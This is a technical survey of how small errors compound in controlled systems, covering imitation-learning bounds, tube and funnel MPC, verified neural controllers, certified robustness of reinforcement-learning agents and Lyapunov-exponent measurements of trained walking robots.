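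Half the demonstrations in this theorem are free of noise. Training only on disturbed runs can leave the learner with an error on the normal path that more data does not remove. Using the disturbed actions as labels, instead of the actions the expert intended, is worse and ruined performance in a HalfCheetah experiment. With correct labels, noise injection did about as well in that experiment as DAgger, which repeatedly runs the learned policy and asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches.

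### Why exact agreement makes long runs easier

The picture is much better for discrete actions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse cloning with the *log loss*, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability. If the expert is deterministic and one of |Π| candidate policies, and each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the lost reward is at most proportional to

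T log|Π| / n

The remaining T is simply the largest possible total reward, so the fraction of reward lost does not depend on the horizon.

The proof considers whole runs instead of adding up errors at separate steps. Suppose a candidate policy has probability p of disagreeing with the expert at least once in a run. The probability that n demonstrations show no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is tiny unless p is small. With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, a policy that fits all the data will typically disagree with the expert in at most about 1.4% of runs, however long they are. This is compatible with the earlier T² lower bound because log|Π| grows in proportion to T if the expert may follow a different rule at every step.

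With continuous actions, the learner almost never matches a deterministic expert exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a function with Lipschitz constant 1 on the interval from 0 to 1. With 1,000 noise-free samples, the typical error can be about 0.001, yet the probability of an exact match at a new point is zero in the worst case. Under the argument, every run therefore counts as a disagreement, just as it did under total variation distance for deterministic motor commands. However, Foster and colleagues found that lost reward did not grow with the horizon on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, so continuous actions do not always cause exponential growth.

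Rounding actions to a finite list makes exact agreement possible, but the rounding error still enters the dynamics. Cao and Xie show that, with a rounding error of ε_q, the loss is at most of order

T√(log|Π|/n) + T²ε_q

if the system is exponentially stable around the expert's runs and the policy's probabilities change gradually with the state. This requires a random policy, because a deterministic one has to jump from one action on the list to another.

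A related result by Cao and Xie bounds the loss for unrounded actions by a multiple of T times the training error. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which also covers policies with Gaussian noise. With noise of standard deviation σ, the multiple is proportional to 1/σ, and if the expert is deterministic, the noise adds about 0.8σ to the training error at each step. The noise's contribution to the bound therefore doesn't depend on σ, and over long runs the bound exceeds the largest possible loss unless the policy hardly responds to the state.

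### What carries over to certified policies

A per-step certificate depends on the policy but not on the dynamics. If Expert 1's readings are wrong by up to 0.01, its action changes by at most 0.014, whichever system it controls. The drift stays below 0.03 in System 1 but can reach 26 in ten steps in System 2. A policy certified in a simulator could fail in the same way on a robot with different dynamics, even though its certificate would still be valid there.

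The lower bounds for imitation do not directly apply to certifying a trained network, because they assume a learner that knows neither the dynamics nor how the expert acts away from the demonstrated path. An engineer certifying a network can evaluate it at any state and, with a model of the dynamics, can also check whether the closed loop is stable. If the loop is stable and the certificates guarantee a small enough deviation at every state within r of the nominal trajectory, the lemma proves that the drift stays within r.

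Reinforcement learning also differs from imitation because the agent experiences the consequences of its own errors during training. Theorems 1 and 4 exclude interaction with the environment during training, so they do not show that an agent trained this way must drift exponentially. The agent may learn to recover from errors, but a high reward does not prove that it has, especially for disturbances it rarely met in training.

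## Tubes and funnels computed to contain the drift

A robot can use a drift bound before it moves by planning a path that stays at least that far from every hazard. *Model predictive control* (MPC) suits this because, at each step, it already uses a model of the dynamics to plan a sequence of actions that respects limits on the state and the actions. The controller executes the first action, then plans again from the resulting state. Ordinary MPC plans as if nothing will disturb the system, so its plan can run right along a limit and leave no room for error.

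### A tube around the plan

In 2005 the control theorists David Mayne, María Seron and Saša Raković published a form of tube-based MPC, which leaves a margin around the plan and computes how large it has to be. The dynamics are

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t)

where A and B are known matrices and w(t) is an unknown disturbance within a known bound. The controller first plans a path z(t) with actions v(t) as if w were zero. The robot then executes

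u(t) = v(t) + K(x(t) − z(t))

where the matrix K sets how strongly it corrects deviations from the plan. Subtracting the planned motion from the actual motion gives the deviation e(t) = x(t) − z(t):

e(t+1) = (A + BK)e(t) + w(t)

The plan no longer appears in this equation, so the deviation follows the same rule along every path. An engineer can therefore compute one bound in advance and use it for all of them.

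The bound is an *invariant set*, which the deviation cannot leave once inside. For the earlier scalar system, with A = 1.1, B = 1, K = −0.6 and a disturbance w of at most 0.01 in either direction, the set is the interval from −0.02 to 0.02. At each step, the feedback halves any deviation in the set to at most 0.01, and the disturbance adds at most another 0.01, so the deviation stays within 0.02. The tube is the planned path with this interval around each state.

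The last step is *constraint tightening*. If the state must stay between −1 and 1, the planner must keep its path between −0.98 and 0.98. The feedback can add up to 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 to an action, so a motor limit of 0.5 becomes 0.488 for the planner. If w is an error in the action and the motor limit applies to the action with that error included, the planner's limit drops by another 0.01, to 0.478. Without feedback, no fixed margin would be enough, because the deviation could exceed the state limit of 1 after 26 steps.

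Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, give an example with much larger disturbances. The system is a double integrator whose position and speed can each be off by up to 0.5 at every step, and the feedback cancels each disturbance completely within five steps. The matrices they report imply a tube that extends 0.925 to either side in position and 1 in speed. These are half the limits of 1.85 and 2, so the planner can use only the other half. It must also reserve 0.88 of the action limit of 2.4 for the feedback. When the controller replans, it may start the new path at any point whose tube contains the actual state. Raković and Mayne prove that the state then converges exponentially to the tube's cross-section around the target.

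The planner can use smaller margins for the near future, because deviations take time to build up. In the scalar example, the next step needs a margin of 0.01 and the one after that 0.015. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) applies this idea to a two-wheeled balancing robot whose input voltage can be wrong by up to 0.075 V. Each margin is the first margin plus 0.815 times the previous one, so after 20 steps the margin is 5.3 times the first.

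So far the controller has known the exact state. If it only has an estimate, the tube must also cover the estimation error. *A Simple and Efficient Tube-based Robust Output Feedback Model Predictive Control Scheme* (2019) computes one invariant set for the drift and the estimation error together, since an error in the estimate leads to a wrong correction.

### Networks that imitate a tube controller

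MPC has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which can be too slow for a fast machine with a small processor, so engineers train neural networks to imitate it. Suppose the network's action is within ε of the tube controller's action at every state from which the tube controller can find a plan. Running the network is then the same as running the tube controller with an action error of at most ε. If the tube allows for errors of that size, its guarantee also holds for the network. The tube also keeps the state inside the region where the bound on the action error holds.

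Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, applied this argument to a DC-DC power converter, which changes one voltage into another by rapid switching. The state is a current and a voltage, and the action is the duty cycle, the fraction of time the switch is on. They designed a tube controller that tolerates action errors of up to 0.1, then trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units each on 5,000 of the controller's decisions.

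A mixed-integer solver then computed the network's largest error exactly by finding the state where the network and the tube controller differ most. This was possible because each unit in the network either outputs zero or passes its input on, and each constraint in the planning problem is either active or not, so yes-or-no variables can describe both controllers. The largest difference was 0.073, less than the 0.1 that the tube allows. The network therefore keeps the converter within its limits from every state where the tube controller has a valid plan, as long as the model is right and nothing else disturbs the system too much.

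The allowance of 0.1 also has to cover all other action errors. The network uses 0.073 of it, which leaves 0.027 for distortion from the switching and for faulty sensors. If a per-step certificate proved that sensor errors could change the network's action by at most 0.027 at every state in the region, the total difference from the tube controller would be at most 0.1. The bound on single actions would then become a guarantee about the whole trajectory. A certificate of 0.05 would not give this guarantee, although the converter might still work.

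A controller with a larger action error can still be stable. Schwan and colleagues also trained a network to imitate an ordinary MPC controller without a tube. Its worst error was 0.24, yet they proved that the loop was stable in a region around the target by checking that a Lyapunov function fell at every step. This check uses the action the network actually takes, whereas the tube has to allow for an error in the most harmful direction. They ran this second network, but not the one with the tube guarantee, on a physical converter, where it computed each action in under 28 microseconds and settled in 2.33 milliseconds without breaking the limits.

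### Nonlinear systems and statistical checks

For a nonlinear system, A + BK changes from state to state, so the margin requires a more general stability condition. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) based it on incremental stability in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*. In their simulation, the controller adjusts the flow of coolant to hold a chemical reactor at an unstable operating point. The flow can range from 0 to 2, and their tube allows for errors of up to 0.0051 in it.

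Even this small error needs a large margin, because deviations in the reactor shrink by only about 0.4% per step. With the constants that Hertneck and colleagues report, the limits on the state are 27% tighter at the end of a 180-step plan and would be about 50% tighter for an endless one. They say that an earlier method that calculated the margin from Lipschitz constants would have allowed an action error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no network could achieve.

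A network trained on 1.6 million states from a grid was tested on 34,980 simulated runs from random starting states. A run passed if the network's action stayed within 0.0051 of the tube controller's until the state was close to the target, and 99.87% of runs passed. *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability, gives 99% confidence that at least 99% of random starts would pass.

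This guarantee is weaker than an exact one. It applies to starting states drawn at random, so an adversary who could choose the start might pick one of the exceptions. The stated confidence also requires the number of runs to be fixed in advance, but the procedure adds runs until the test succeeds. However, a failed run only means that the action error was too large at some point, so the reactor may still have remained stable.

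Ahn, Mhammedi and colleagues (2022), in *Model Predictive Control via On-Policy Imitation Learning*, criticise this approach as a variant of behaviour cloning, with the same compounding errors. The objection is fairly weak here, because Hertneck and colleagues trained on a grid covering the whole region and tested the network on its own trajectories. Ahn and colleagues also imitate a robust form of MPC, but they train a separate controller for each time step, using states that the previous controllers reach. They eventually switch to a fixed linear controller.

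The whole procedure took Hertneck and colleagues about 500 hours of computing. Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees*, needed 9 hours for the same reactor. They replaced the network with *kernel interpolation*, which estimates an action from nearby samples and gives an error bound at every state. Their algorithm divides the region into smaller and smaller boxes until the bound falls below the chosen ε. However, the bound depends on a measure of how complicated the MPC policy is, which the algorithm estimates by heuristic extrapolation. If the estimate is too low, the error can exceed ε without warning.

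### Choosing the error before training

Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, start from the allowed error ε and calculate how densely the training states have to cover the region. Suppose the network's error is at most ε_D at every training state, and every other state lies within δ of one. Over that distance the MPC action can change by at most L_MPC δ and the network's action by at most L_NN δ, where L_MPC and L_NN are their Lipschitz constants. The error anywhere is therefore at most

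ε_D + (L_MPC + L_NN) δ

Setting this equal to ε gives the largest permissible distance:

δ = (ε − ε_D) / (L_MPC + L_NN)

If the tube controller tolerates action errors of ε, the network needs no separate check afterwards. However, the theorem requires the MPC policy to have a Lipschitz constant, and some nonlinear controllers don't have one.

To make the condition easier to meet, Alsmeier and colleagues trained a network to match the slope of the MPC policy as well as its actions, and penalised large weights. On a simulated pendulum, this reduced ε_D from 3.23 to 1.82 and L_NN from 384 to 208. These numbers are still much too large for a practical guarantee. Even if L_MPC were zero, every state would have to lie within 0.0009 of a training state to ensure an error below 2, which is about a fifth of the greatest torque that gravity exerts on the pendulum. A square grid that fine would have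 about 17 million points, and the experiment used 350. Both networks swung the pendulum up and stabilised it, but they broke the limits on the state at 47% and 40% of the steps. The experiment therefore supports the training method but does not test the guarantee.

### Funnels

An aeroplane in a tight turn responds to the same error differently from one moment to the next, so a margin of constant size may be too small in one part of the turn and wasteful in another. A *funnel* is a tube whose width changes along the trajectory. Let V(x, t) measure how far the state x is from the planned state at time t, and let the funnel contain all states with V(x, t) ≤ ρ(t). The state cannot leave if, wherever V = ρ,

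dV/dt ≤ dρ/dt

for every disturbance within the bound. At the edge of the funnel, V then never rises faster than the edge itself moves.

Consider the closed loop dx/dt = −x + x³ + w, where w is at most 0.1 in either direction, the planned state is zero and V is |x|. At a distance ρ from zero, the worst disturbance gives

dV/dt = −ρ + ρ³ + 0.1

With a disturbance of at most 0.1, a state at distance ρ from zero moves outward at a rate of at most −ρ + ρ³ + 0.1 per second. This bound falls steadily from −0.092 at ρ = 0.2 to −0.275 at ρ = 0.5, so the funnel can start with a radius of 0.5 and narrow by 0.09 per second until it reaches 0.2. It can never become narrower than about 0.101, where the disturbance balances the pull towards zero. If it starts wider than about 0.946, the cubic term can push the state out.

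For systems with more state variables, engineers use sum-of-squares programming for this check. The method tries to write a polynomial as a sum of squares, and if it succeeds, the polynomial cannot be negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, so it is positive for every x. For a funnel, the polynomial is the difference between the two sides of the condition above, and the solver can adjust ρ(t) to widen or narrow the funnel.

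Russ Tedrake's 2009 *LQR-trees* algorithm connects funnels into a route to a goal. LQR stands for linear-quadratic regulator, a standard way of choosing the feedback K by weighing deviations against control effort. The algorithm first computes a region around the goal from which the robot is certain to reach it. It then picks a state outside that region, plans a path from there, and computes a funnel that ends inside the region. It repeats this to build a tree of funnels, each ending inside another. A robot that starts in any of them can follow the chain to the goal.

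Anirudha Majumdar and Tedrake adapted the idea to obstacles that a robot discovers only as it moves. In *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (2017), they computed funnels in advance for a collection of manoeuvres, allowing for disturbances and model errors. In flight, the planner shifts these funnels to the aircraft's current position and searches for a sequence that touches no obstacle. A small fixed-wing aeroplane avoided obstacles this way at about 12 miles per hour (5 m/s). The flights showed that such funnels can be narrow enough for a real aircraft to use, but did not confirm the assumptions behind the proof, which include a bound on the disturbances and a polynomial approximation of the aircraft's equations.

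A contraction metric provides a tube around every trajectory in its region, which avoids computing a new funnel for each manoeuvre, but this tube can be wide. Harapanahalli and colleagues guaranteed a contraction rate of 0.1 and a condition number of 50 for their quadrotor, which gives a tube radius about 70 times the size of the disturbance.

### Training on states inside the tube

A tube can also supply the corrections that noise injection adds to a policy's training data, without any need to disturb the robot. Tagliabue, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration-Efficient Guided Policy Search via Imitation of Robust Tube MPC*, selected extra states from a box around the tube at every step of a demonstration and labelled each one with the action

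v + K(x − z)

This takes only a multiplication and an addition, so generating the extra data takes far less computation than solving the planning problem again. One version of the method uses every corner of the box, adding 2ⁿ states for n state variables. The other uses the centre of each face, adding 2n. With ten variables, that is 1,024 extra states using corners or 20 using face centres.

Tagliabue and colleagues trained a policy for a multirotor on one demonstration from a simulator without disturbances. The real multirotor followed its trajectory despite wind-like disturbances. In their comparisons, the method needed fewer demonstrations than DAgger or *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator's dynamics during training. It also handled disturbances absent from training better. But they did not prove a bound on the difference between the policy and the tube controller, so the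 policy's trajectory is not guaranteed to stay in the tube.

Tagliabue and colleagues note that engineers without a reliable model of the disturbances can also learn the tube from data. A learned tube describes the deviations in the recorded runs, so any guarantee for new runs requires assuming that they will resemble the recorded ones.

### What a tube requires

The guarantee holds only while w stays within its assumed bound. In the scalar example, if a single push of 0.05 arrives when the deviation is already 0.02, the deviation jumps to 0.06 and then falls back towards the tube, to at most 0.04 and 0.03 at the next two steps. If the plan was at 0.98 , the state reaches 1.04 and exceeds its limit. Designing for pushes of 0.05 would prevent this, but it would widen the tube to ±0.1 and lower the planner's limit to 0.9 on every run, including those with no large push.

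Slow recovery can use up all the available space. With a growth factor of 0.99 instead of 0.5, a disturbance of 0.01 requires a tube of ±1, which leaves the planner no room to move. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) addresses this problem for systems whose models come from data. If tightening the limits leaves no usable states or actions, the designer has to reduce either the uncertainty or the time between control updates. More frequent updates help because the method also reserves a margin, proportional to the time between updates, for motion during that time, when the state could cross a limit and come back unnoticed.

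The computations also become much harder as state variables are added. The converter, the reactor, the pendulum and Raković and Mayne's double integrator have only two state variables each. Alsmeier and colleagues' method needs a training grid, which has the same problem with added variables as Preciado's grid for contraction. Schwan and colleagues' exact check avoids a grid, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of units in the network and constraints in the planning problem.

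Contact can violate another assumption behind the tubes and funnels above, that small deviations have small effects at the next moment. A gripper that arrives a millimetre too far to one side may slide past an object it would otherwise have grasped. The tube would then have to contain both outcomes, and a margin around a single planned path can do that only by becoming very wide.

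## Certificates computed for neural policies, from single actions to whole episodes

A tube or a Lyapunov function requires equations for the dynamics. A game like Pong, which the policy plays from raw images, has no convenient equations, but a simulator can run it thousands of times. Wu and colleagues used simulators to compute two kinds of certificate for the same trained agents, one for single actions and one for the reward of a whole run. Their framework, CROP, therefore shows how well the first predicts the second.

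### A certified radius for one action

The agents in CROP are *Q-networks*, which estimate the future reward of each available action and take the action with the highest estimate. Those estimates can jump when a few pixels change. CROP smooths them by averaging over copies of the reading with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The averages change only gradually with the reading, so a small error cannot change which action is chosen when its average is well above the others.

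Rescale the averages to lie between 0 and 1, and let q₁ and q₂ be the highest and second highest. The action stays the same for any error in the reading of size up to

r = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.6, the radius r is about 0.14. A larger σ multiplies the radius directly, but the extra noise also brings q₁ and q₂ closer together, so the best σ depends on the agent and the game.

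Wu and colleagues estimated each average from 10,000 noisy copies. To allow for sampling error, they certified an action only if q₁ exceeded q₂ by at least 0.024. This took 2 to 9 seconds per state, and the agent has to do the same averaging whenever it acts.

Each certificate holds with 95% confidence. By the paper's formula, the confidence that the certificates for N states all hold is 0.95ᴺ, which is below one half for 14 states. The true figure is probably much higher, because the allowance for sampling error is conservative. Raising the required gap from 0.024 to about 0.058 would give 95% confidence that the certificates for a million states all hold.

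### A tree of possible runs

If errors could change some of the agent's actions during a run, CROP searches the runs that could result. For each action, it computes the error size below which the agent cannot choose that action. Given a limit ε on the error at each step, it simulates every action the agent could still choose, every action it could choose after that, and so on. The certificate is the lowest total reward on any branch. The search requires a deterministic game, a fixed starting state and a simulator that can return to earlier states.

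With two possible actions at every step, there are 1,024 runs after 10 steps and about 10⁶⁰ after 200. CROP saves work by reusing results when branches reach the same state. If rewards are never negative, it also abandons a branch once its reward reaches the lowest total found so far, which helps when points are rare. Wu and colleagues searched 200 steps of Pong and of Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, although some searches took four to five days. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns a point at every step, a branch reaches the lowest total only near its end. They searched 10 steps of this game, which can last 200.

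The σ that gives the largest action radius may not give the highest certified reward. For a Freeway agent trained with RadialRL, a method that penalises the worst-case loss under perturbation, the action radius was largest, at 1.6, when σ was 1.0. But for errors of up to 1.2, the certified reward was 1 point at σ = 1.0 and 2 points at σ = 0.75. An agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty had a certified reward of 3 points at σ = 0.005, for errors of up to 0.001, and only 1 point at large σ, even though its action radius kept growing as σ rose to 4.

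A large radius means that the smoothed policy's action is hard to change, not that the action is good. A policy that always moved the chicken forwards would have an infinite radius, but cars would still hit the chicken. The radii are also averages over ten episodes of 500 steps, but a single weak state can lower the reward bound for a run.

In Pong, the radius was large while the ball approached the agent's paddle and small while it flew towards the opponent, when the agent's move hardly mattered. Many of the missing action certificates were therefore for fairly harmless moments. The search still has to branch at those moments, and Wu and colleagues could certify a nonzero reward only for small errors and small σ.

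CROP also has a faster method that treats the whole run as one function of all its readings. The agent adds noise to each reading once, and T errors of size ε count as a single error of size ε√T. Over 500 steps with ε = 0.1σ, the median reward under attack is at least the 1.3rd percentile of the reward without an attack. When ε exceeds about 0.15σ, the 10,000 sampled runs contain too few low-reward runs to give a bound. The proof fails if the attacker can react to noise from earlier steps.

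### One error budget for the whole episode

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound that does cover attackers who react. Their agent also adds Gaussian noise to each reading, but the attacker has a single budget B for all the errors δ(t) in an episode:

√(‖δ(1)‖² + … + ‖δ(T)‖²) ≤ B

If the noisy agent succeeds with probability at least p when there is no attack, it succeeds under any attack within the budget with probability at least

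Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Success can mean winning a game or scoring above some threshold. Adding up the bounds for all thresholds gives a bound on the expected reward. The theorem requires no model of the dynamics, allows any action to change, and works for continuous actions.

The bound doesn't depend on the dynamics because the attack acts only through noisy readings. A shift that is small compared with the noise barely changes the distribution of readings, so it barely changes the probability of any outcome. Two individual runs may still diverge exponentially, but the distribution of runs hardly changes. The proof is more complicated when the attacker sees the noise and adapts to it. Kumar and colleagues showed that, in the worst possible game, such an attacker can do no better than to use the whole budget on one number in the first reading. Few real games depend so heavily on their first frame,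 so the bound may be very conservative for them.

The price is the shared budget. A budget of 0.4 over 200 steps allows an error of only 0.4/√200, or about 0.028, at each step if the attacker spreads it evenly. A sensor that is always wrong by the same amount eventually uses up any budget. For an agent with σ = 0.2 that succeeds 95% of the time without an attack, a constant error of 0.01 has this effect:

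| Steps | Budget used | Guaranteed chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 87% |
| 400 | 0.2 | 74% |
| 1,600 | 0.4 | 36% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.04% |

The guarantee weakens with the square root of the horizon, which is much slower than exponential growth. But it weakens just as fast for a stable closed loop, even though the drift there would level off, because the theorem cannot account for stability.

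Kumar and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 episodes per agent. In CartPole and a one-round version of Pong, which lasts about 100 steps, the certified average reward was higher than the reward undefended agents got under attack. The certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong. Because the sample is finite, even if an agent won all 10,000 games, the theorem could guarantee that it wins at least half only for budgets up to about 3.4σ.

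### Better bounds and better agents

Later work improved the calculation and the training. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaced the sum over thresholds with an optimisation problem and obtained tighter bounds at large budgets, especially in Freeway. It also covered other ways of measuring the total error.

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to have larger certified rewards. Its method, CAMP, penalises a Q-network when its two highest estimates are too close together. Because this penalty can inflate the estimates, the network also learns to imitate a second network trained without it. The training relies on approximations, but the final certificates come from Kumar and colleagues' theorem and do not depend on those approximations.

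For CartPole agents that see the last five observations, CAMP doubled the certified reward at σ = 0.4 for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. The largest of these budgets allows an error of 0.07 per step over 200 steps. CAMP did so without making every action secure. Over 10,000 games, the smallest gap between the two highest estimates was at most about 0.0002 for every CartPole agent, so some choices were still almost ties.

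The gains in Pong were smaller, and clearest for budgets between 11.25 and 63.75 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 255. Even if the attacker uses a budget of 63.75 on a single 84 × 84 frame, spreading it evenly changes each pixel by less than one grey level. In most of the environments, training took about twice as long as training with noise alone.

Li and colleagues certified a score that penalises unreliable agents:

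(1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

where R is the total reward and β is negative. For small β, this is roughly the average reward minus |β|/2 times its variance. With β = −0.6, an agent that earns 1 in 90% of runs and 0 in the rest scores 0.87 instead of 0.9.

They also trained agents with different values of β. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task, the certified bounds rose as β decreased from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. The gain over ordinary training was largest for large budgets, possibly because those bounds depend almost entirely on an agent's worst runs. At the noise level of 0.05 used in this task, a budget of 0.2 allows the probability of an outcome to change by up to 95 percentage points.

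Caution can help in a maintenance problem where repairing a worn machine costs 2 and waiting until it fails costs 5. Cautious agents repair the machine earlier, so a wrong reading of the wear is less likely to change their decision. An agent that repaired at every step would be unaffected by wrong readings but would pay 2 each time.

Li and colleagues assume that the attacker perturbs only the first reading, on the grounds that the effects of this perturbation carry through the run. That alone does not justify the assumption, since an attacker in Pong might do more damage by perturbing a reading just before the ball arrives. Kumar and colleagues' theorem supplies the missing justification, because it limits how much any attack within the budget can change the probability of any outcome.

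### Following a set of states

*Reachability analysis* bounds where the agent can be, rather than its reward. It begins with a set that contains every possible starting state. If the sensors can be wrong, the analysis enlarges this set by the allowed error before passing it to the policy. It then computes a set that contains every action the policy could choose and a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats from there. If none of the state sets touches a hazard, no run can reach one. The width of each state set also bounds the drift at that step.

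The sets need simple shapes, and a simple shape rarely fits exactly. For example, suppose a closed loop turns the state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step and moves it 20% closer. A square of possible states becomes a smaller, tilted square, and an upright box around it must be √2 times as wide as the tilted square's side. The next step turns the whole box, including corners that no state can reach, so the error compounds. The boxes grow by a factor of 0.8 × √2, or about 1.13, per step. If the states start within 0.01 of zero in each direction, the box extends to about 4.8 after 50 steps, while the true states are within 0.00000015.

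Because of this *wrapping effect*, the computed bound grows exponentially even though the drift fades. More flexible shapes reduce the problem. A *zonotope*, a centre plus a sum of line segments, can rotate without growing, so it would follow the states in this example exactly. A *Taylor model* describes the states with a polynomial and a small error interval. But nonlinear dynamics and the network itself add new approximation errors at every step, and an unstable loop amplifies them. So when a proof fails, it can be unclear whether the agent is unsafe or the sets are too loose.

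Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest competition for software that does this. Four tools tackled 12 benchmarks, which were the same as the year before. CORA uses a curved kind of zonotope, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach use Taylor models, and immrax uses boxes and polytopes. CROWN-Reach also divides the starting set into smaller pieces. Three of the benchmarks show the scale of the problems:

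| System | Starting states | What the tool must prove | Policy decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with cruise control | Lead car anywhere in a 20 m stretch | Safe distance for 5 s after the lead car brakes | 50 |
| Cart with a rotating arm | Range of 0.1 in each of four variables | All variables stay within ±2 for 20 s | 20 |
| Steered vehicle | Range of 0.05 in each position coordinate | Reaches a target region within 10 s | 50 |

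By comparison, a standard run of a simulated walking robot has 1,000 steps. These problems also concern uncertain starting states more than faulty sensors. Only the steered vehicle has a disturbance, which changes its acceleration by at most 0.0001. The immrax results apply to a slightly different loop, in which the policy updates its action continuously instead of at fixed intervals.

A separate competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), compares how fast tools can verify networks and how large those networks can be. According to Sasaki and colleagues, it focuses on networks outside the control loop, so a tool that does well there may still be unable to follow a policy through many steps.

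### Training against the bounds

A policy can be safe but hard to verify, so some researchers include the bounds in training. Chenxi Yang, Greg Anderson and Swarat Chaudhuri did this in 2023 with CAROL, which learns a model of the dynamics while it trains the policy. CAROL uses *abstract interpretation*, which runs a program on sets of values instead of single values, to pass sets of possible readings through the policy and the learned model. This gives a lower bound on the reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise that bound. On four simulated robots, CAROL's certified rewards were much higher than those of two other robust training methods, but its performance under actual attacks was similar. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from making the policies easier to verify rather than more resistant to attack. The certificate also depends on a limit on the learned model's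 error.

In 2024, Manuel Wendl, Lukas Koller, Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff introduced *set-based reinforcement learning*. During training, they pass a zonotope of possible readings through the policy to get a set of actions, and they favour policies that earn a high reward and keep this set small. The guarantee for a whole run comes from reachability analysis of the trained policy with known dynamics.

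| Method | What it certifies | Horizon | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROP, action radius | The chosen action does not change | One step | Fixed set of actions, smoothed policy |
| CROP, tree search | Lowest reward from one starting state | 200 steps in Atari games, 10 in CartPole | Deterministic simulator, error limit at each step |
| CROP, whole-run smoothing | Average or percentile of the reward | 500 steps in Atari games | Attacker cannot react to the noise |
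| Policy smoothing | Expected reward or chance of success | About 100 steps in Pong, up to 999 in a car-driving task | One error budget per episode, noise added to every reading |
| CAMP | Expected reward | Up to 200 steps in CartPole | As for policy smoothing, with a fixed set of actions |
| Risk-sensitive bounds | Reward adjusted for risk | One episode | One error budget per episode, noise added to every reading |
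| Reachability analysis | Every state the agent can reach | 20 to 50 decisions in the benchmarks described here | Known dynamics, bounded starting set and disturbances |
| CAROL | Worst-case reward | A fixed number of steps | Learned model with limited error |
| Set-based reinforcement learning | Worst-case reward, through reachability analysis | A fixed number of steps | Known dynamics, bounded sensor error |

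## Simulator measurements of how perturbations grow under learned policies

For runs much longer than those in the reachability benchmarks, researchers often measure drift instead of proving a limit on it. They start two copies of the simulator in almost the same state, run the same policy in both, and record how fast their states diverge.

### The Lyapunov exponent and how to estimate it

If the copies start a distance δ apart, the Lyapunov exponent of the closed loop is

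λ = lim (t → ∞) lim (δ → 0) (1/t) ln(‖x′(t) − x(t)‖ / δ)

On average, drift changes by a factor of e^λ per step. In the earlier scalar system, λ is ln 1.1 = 0.095 when the agent replays recorded actions and ln 0.5 = −0.69 when it uses the feedback u = −0.6x. When λ is positive, drift doubles every ln 2/λ steps.

The starting distance has to shrink to zero before t grows, because drift stops growing once it is as large as the system's range of motion. Suppose two copies of the system start 0.0001 apart, and the distance grows fivefold every ten steps until it levels off near 1. Growth stops after about 57 steps. Measuring the distance only at the start and after 1,000 steps would give a rate of 0.009 per step, but the true rate is (ln 5)/10 ≈ 0.16 per step.

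Giancarlo Benettin and colleagues published the usual remedy in 1980. Run both copies for ten steps and record the factor by which their distance has grown. Then move the second copy back to a distance δ from the first, keeping it in the same direction, and repeat. If the distances just before each reset are d₁, d₂ and so on, the estimate after M rounds is

λ ≈ [ln(d₁/δ) + … + ln(d_M/δ)] / (10M)

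Almost any initial difference gradually turns towards the direction of fastest growth, so this procedure finds the largest rate. A system with N state variables has N exponents. *The Lyapunov Characteristic Exponents and their computation* (2008) describes how to find the others by following several differences at once and, at each reset, removing from each one the part that points along the earlier ones, so that they don't all end up pointing the same way.

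The sum of the exponents is the rate at which a small volume of states grows or shrinks. If the largest exponent is positive but the sum is negative, neighbouring runs separate exponentially while staying within a limited region, which is called *chaos*.

### Chaos in trained walking robots

Young and Pugeault (*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) applied this method to seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control problems. In the three simplest, the agent moves a point mass to a target, balances a pole on a cart, or swings the pole up and then balances it. In the other four, a two-legged robot called Walker stands, walks or runs, and another robot called Cheetah runs. Both robots have 18 state variables.

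They trained agents with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), TD3 and Dreamer V3, using three random seeds for each algorithm and task. For each agent, they estimated the exponents from 20 starting states, with displacements of 10⁻⁴, runs of 1,000 steps and a reset every ten steps.

With no actions, the exponent was zero in every task. In the three simple tasks, SAC and TD3 agents had negative exponents, so small differences faded, but Dreamer V3 agents were slightly chaotic. On the Walker and Cheetah tasks, agents from all three algorithms were chaotic.

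In one example, a SAC agent walked from starting positions that differed only by 0.0005 degrees in torso angle. The runs separated after about 50 steps and earned noticeably different total rewards. Dreamer V3 agents had an exponent of 0.16 on the same task. At that rate, a difference grows about 3,200-fold in 50 steps, so 0.0005 degrees would become 1.6 degrees.

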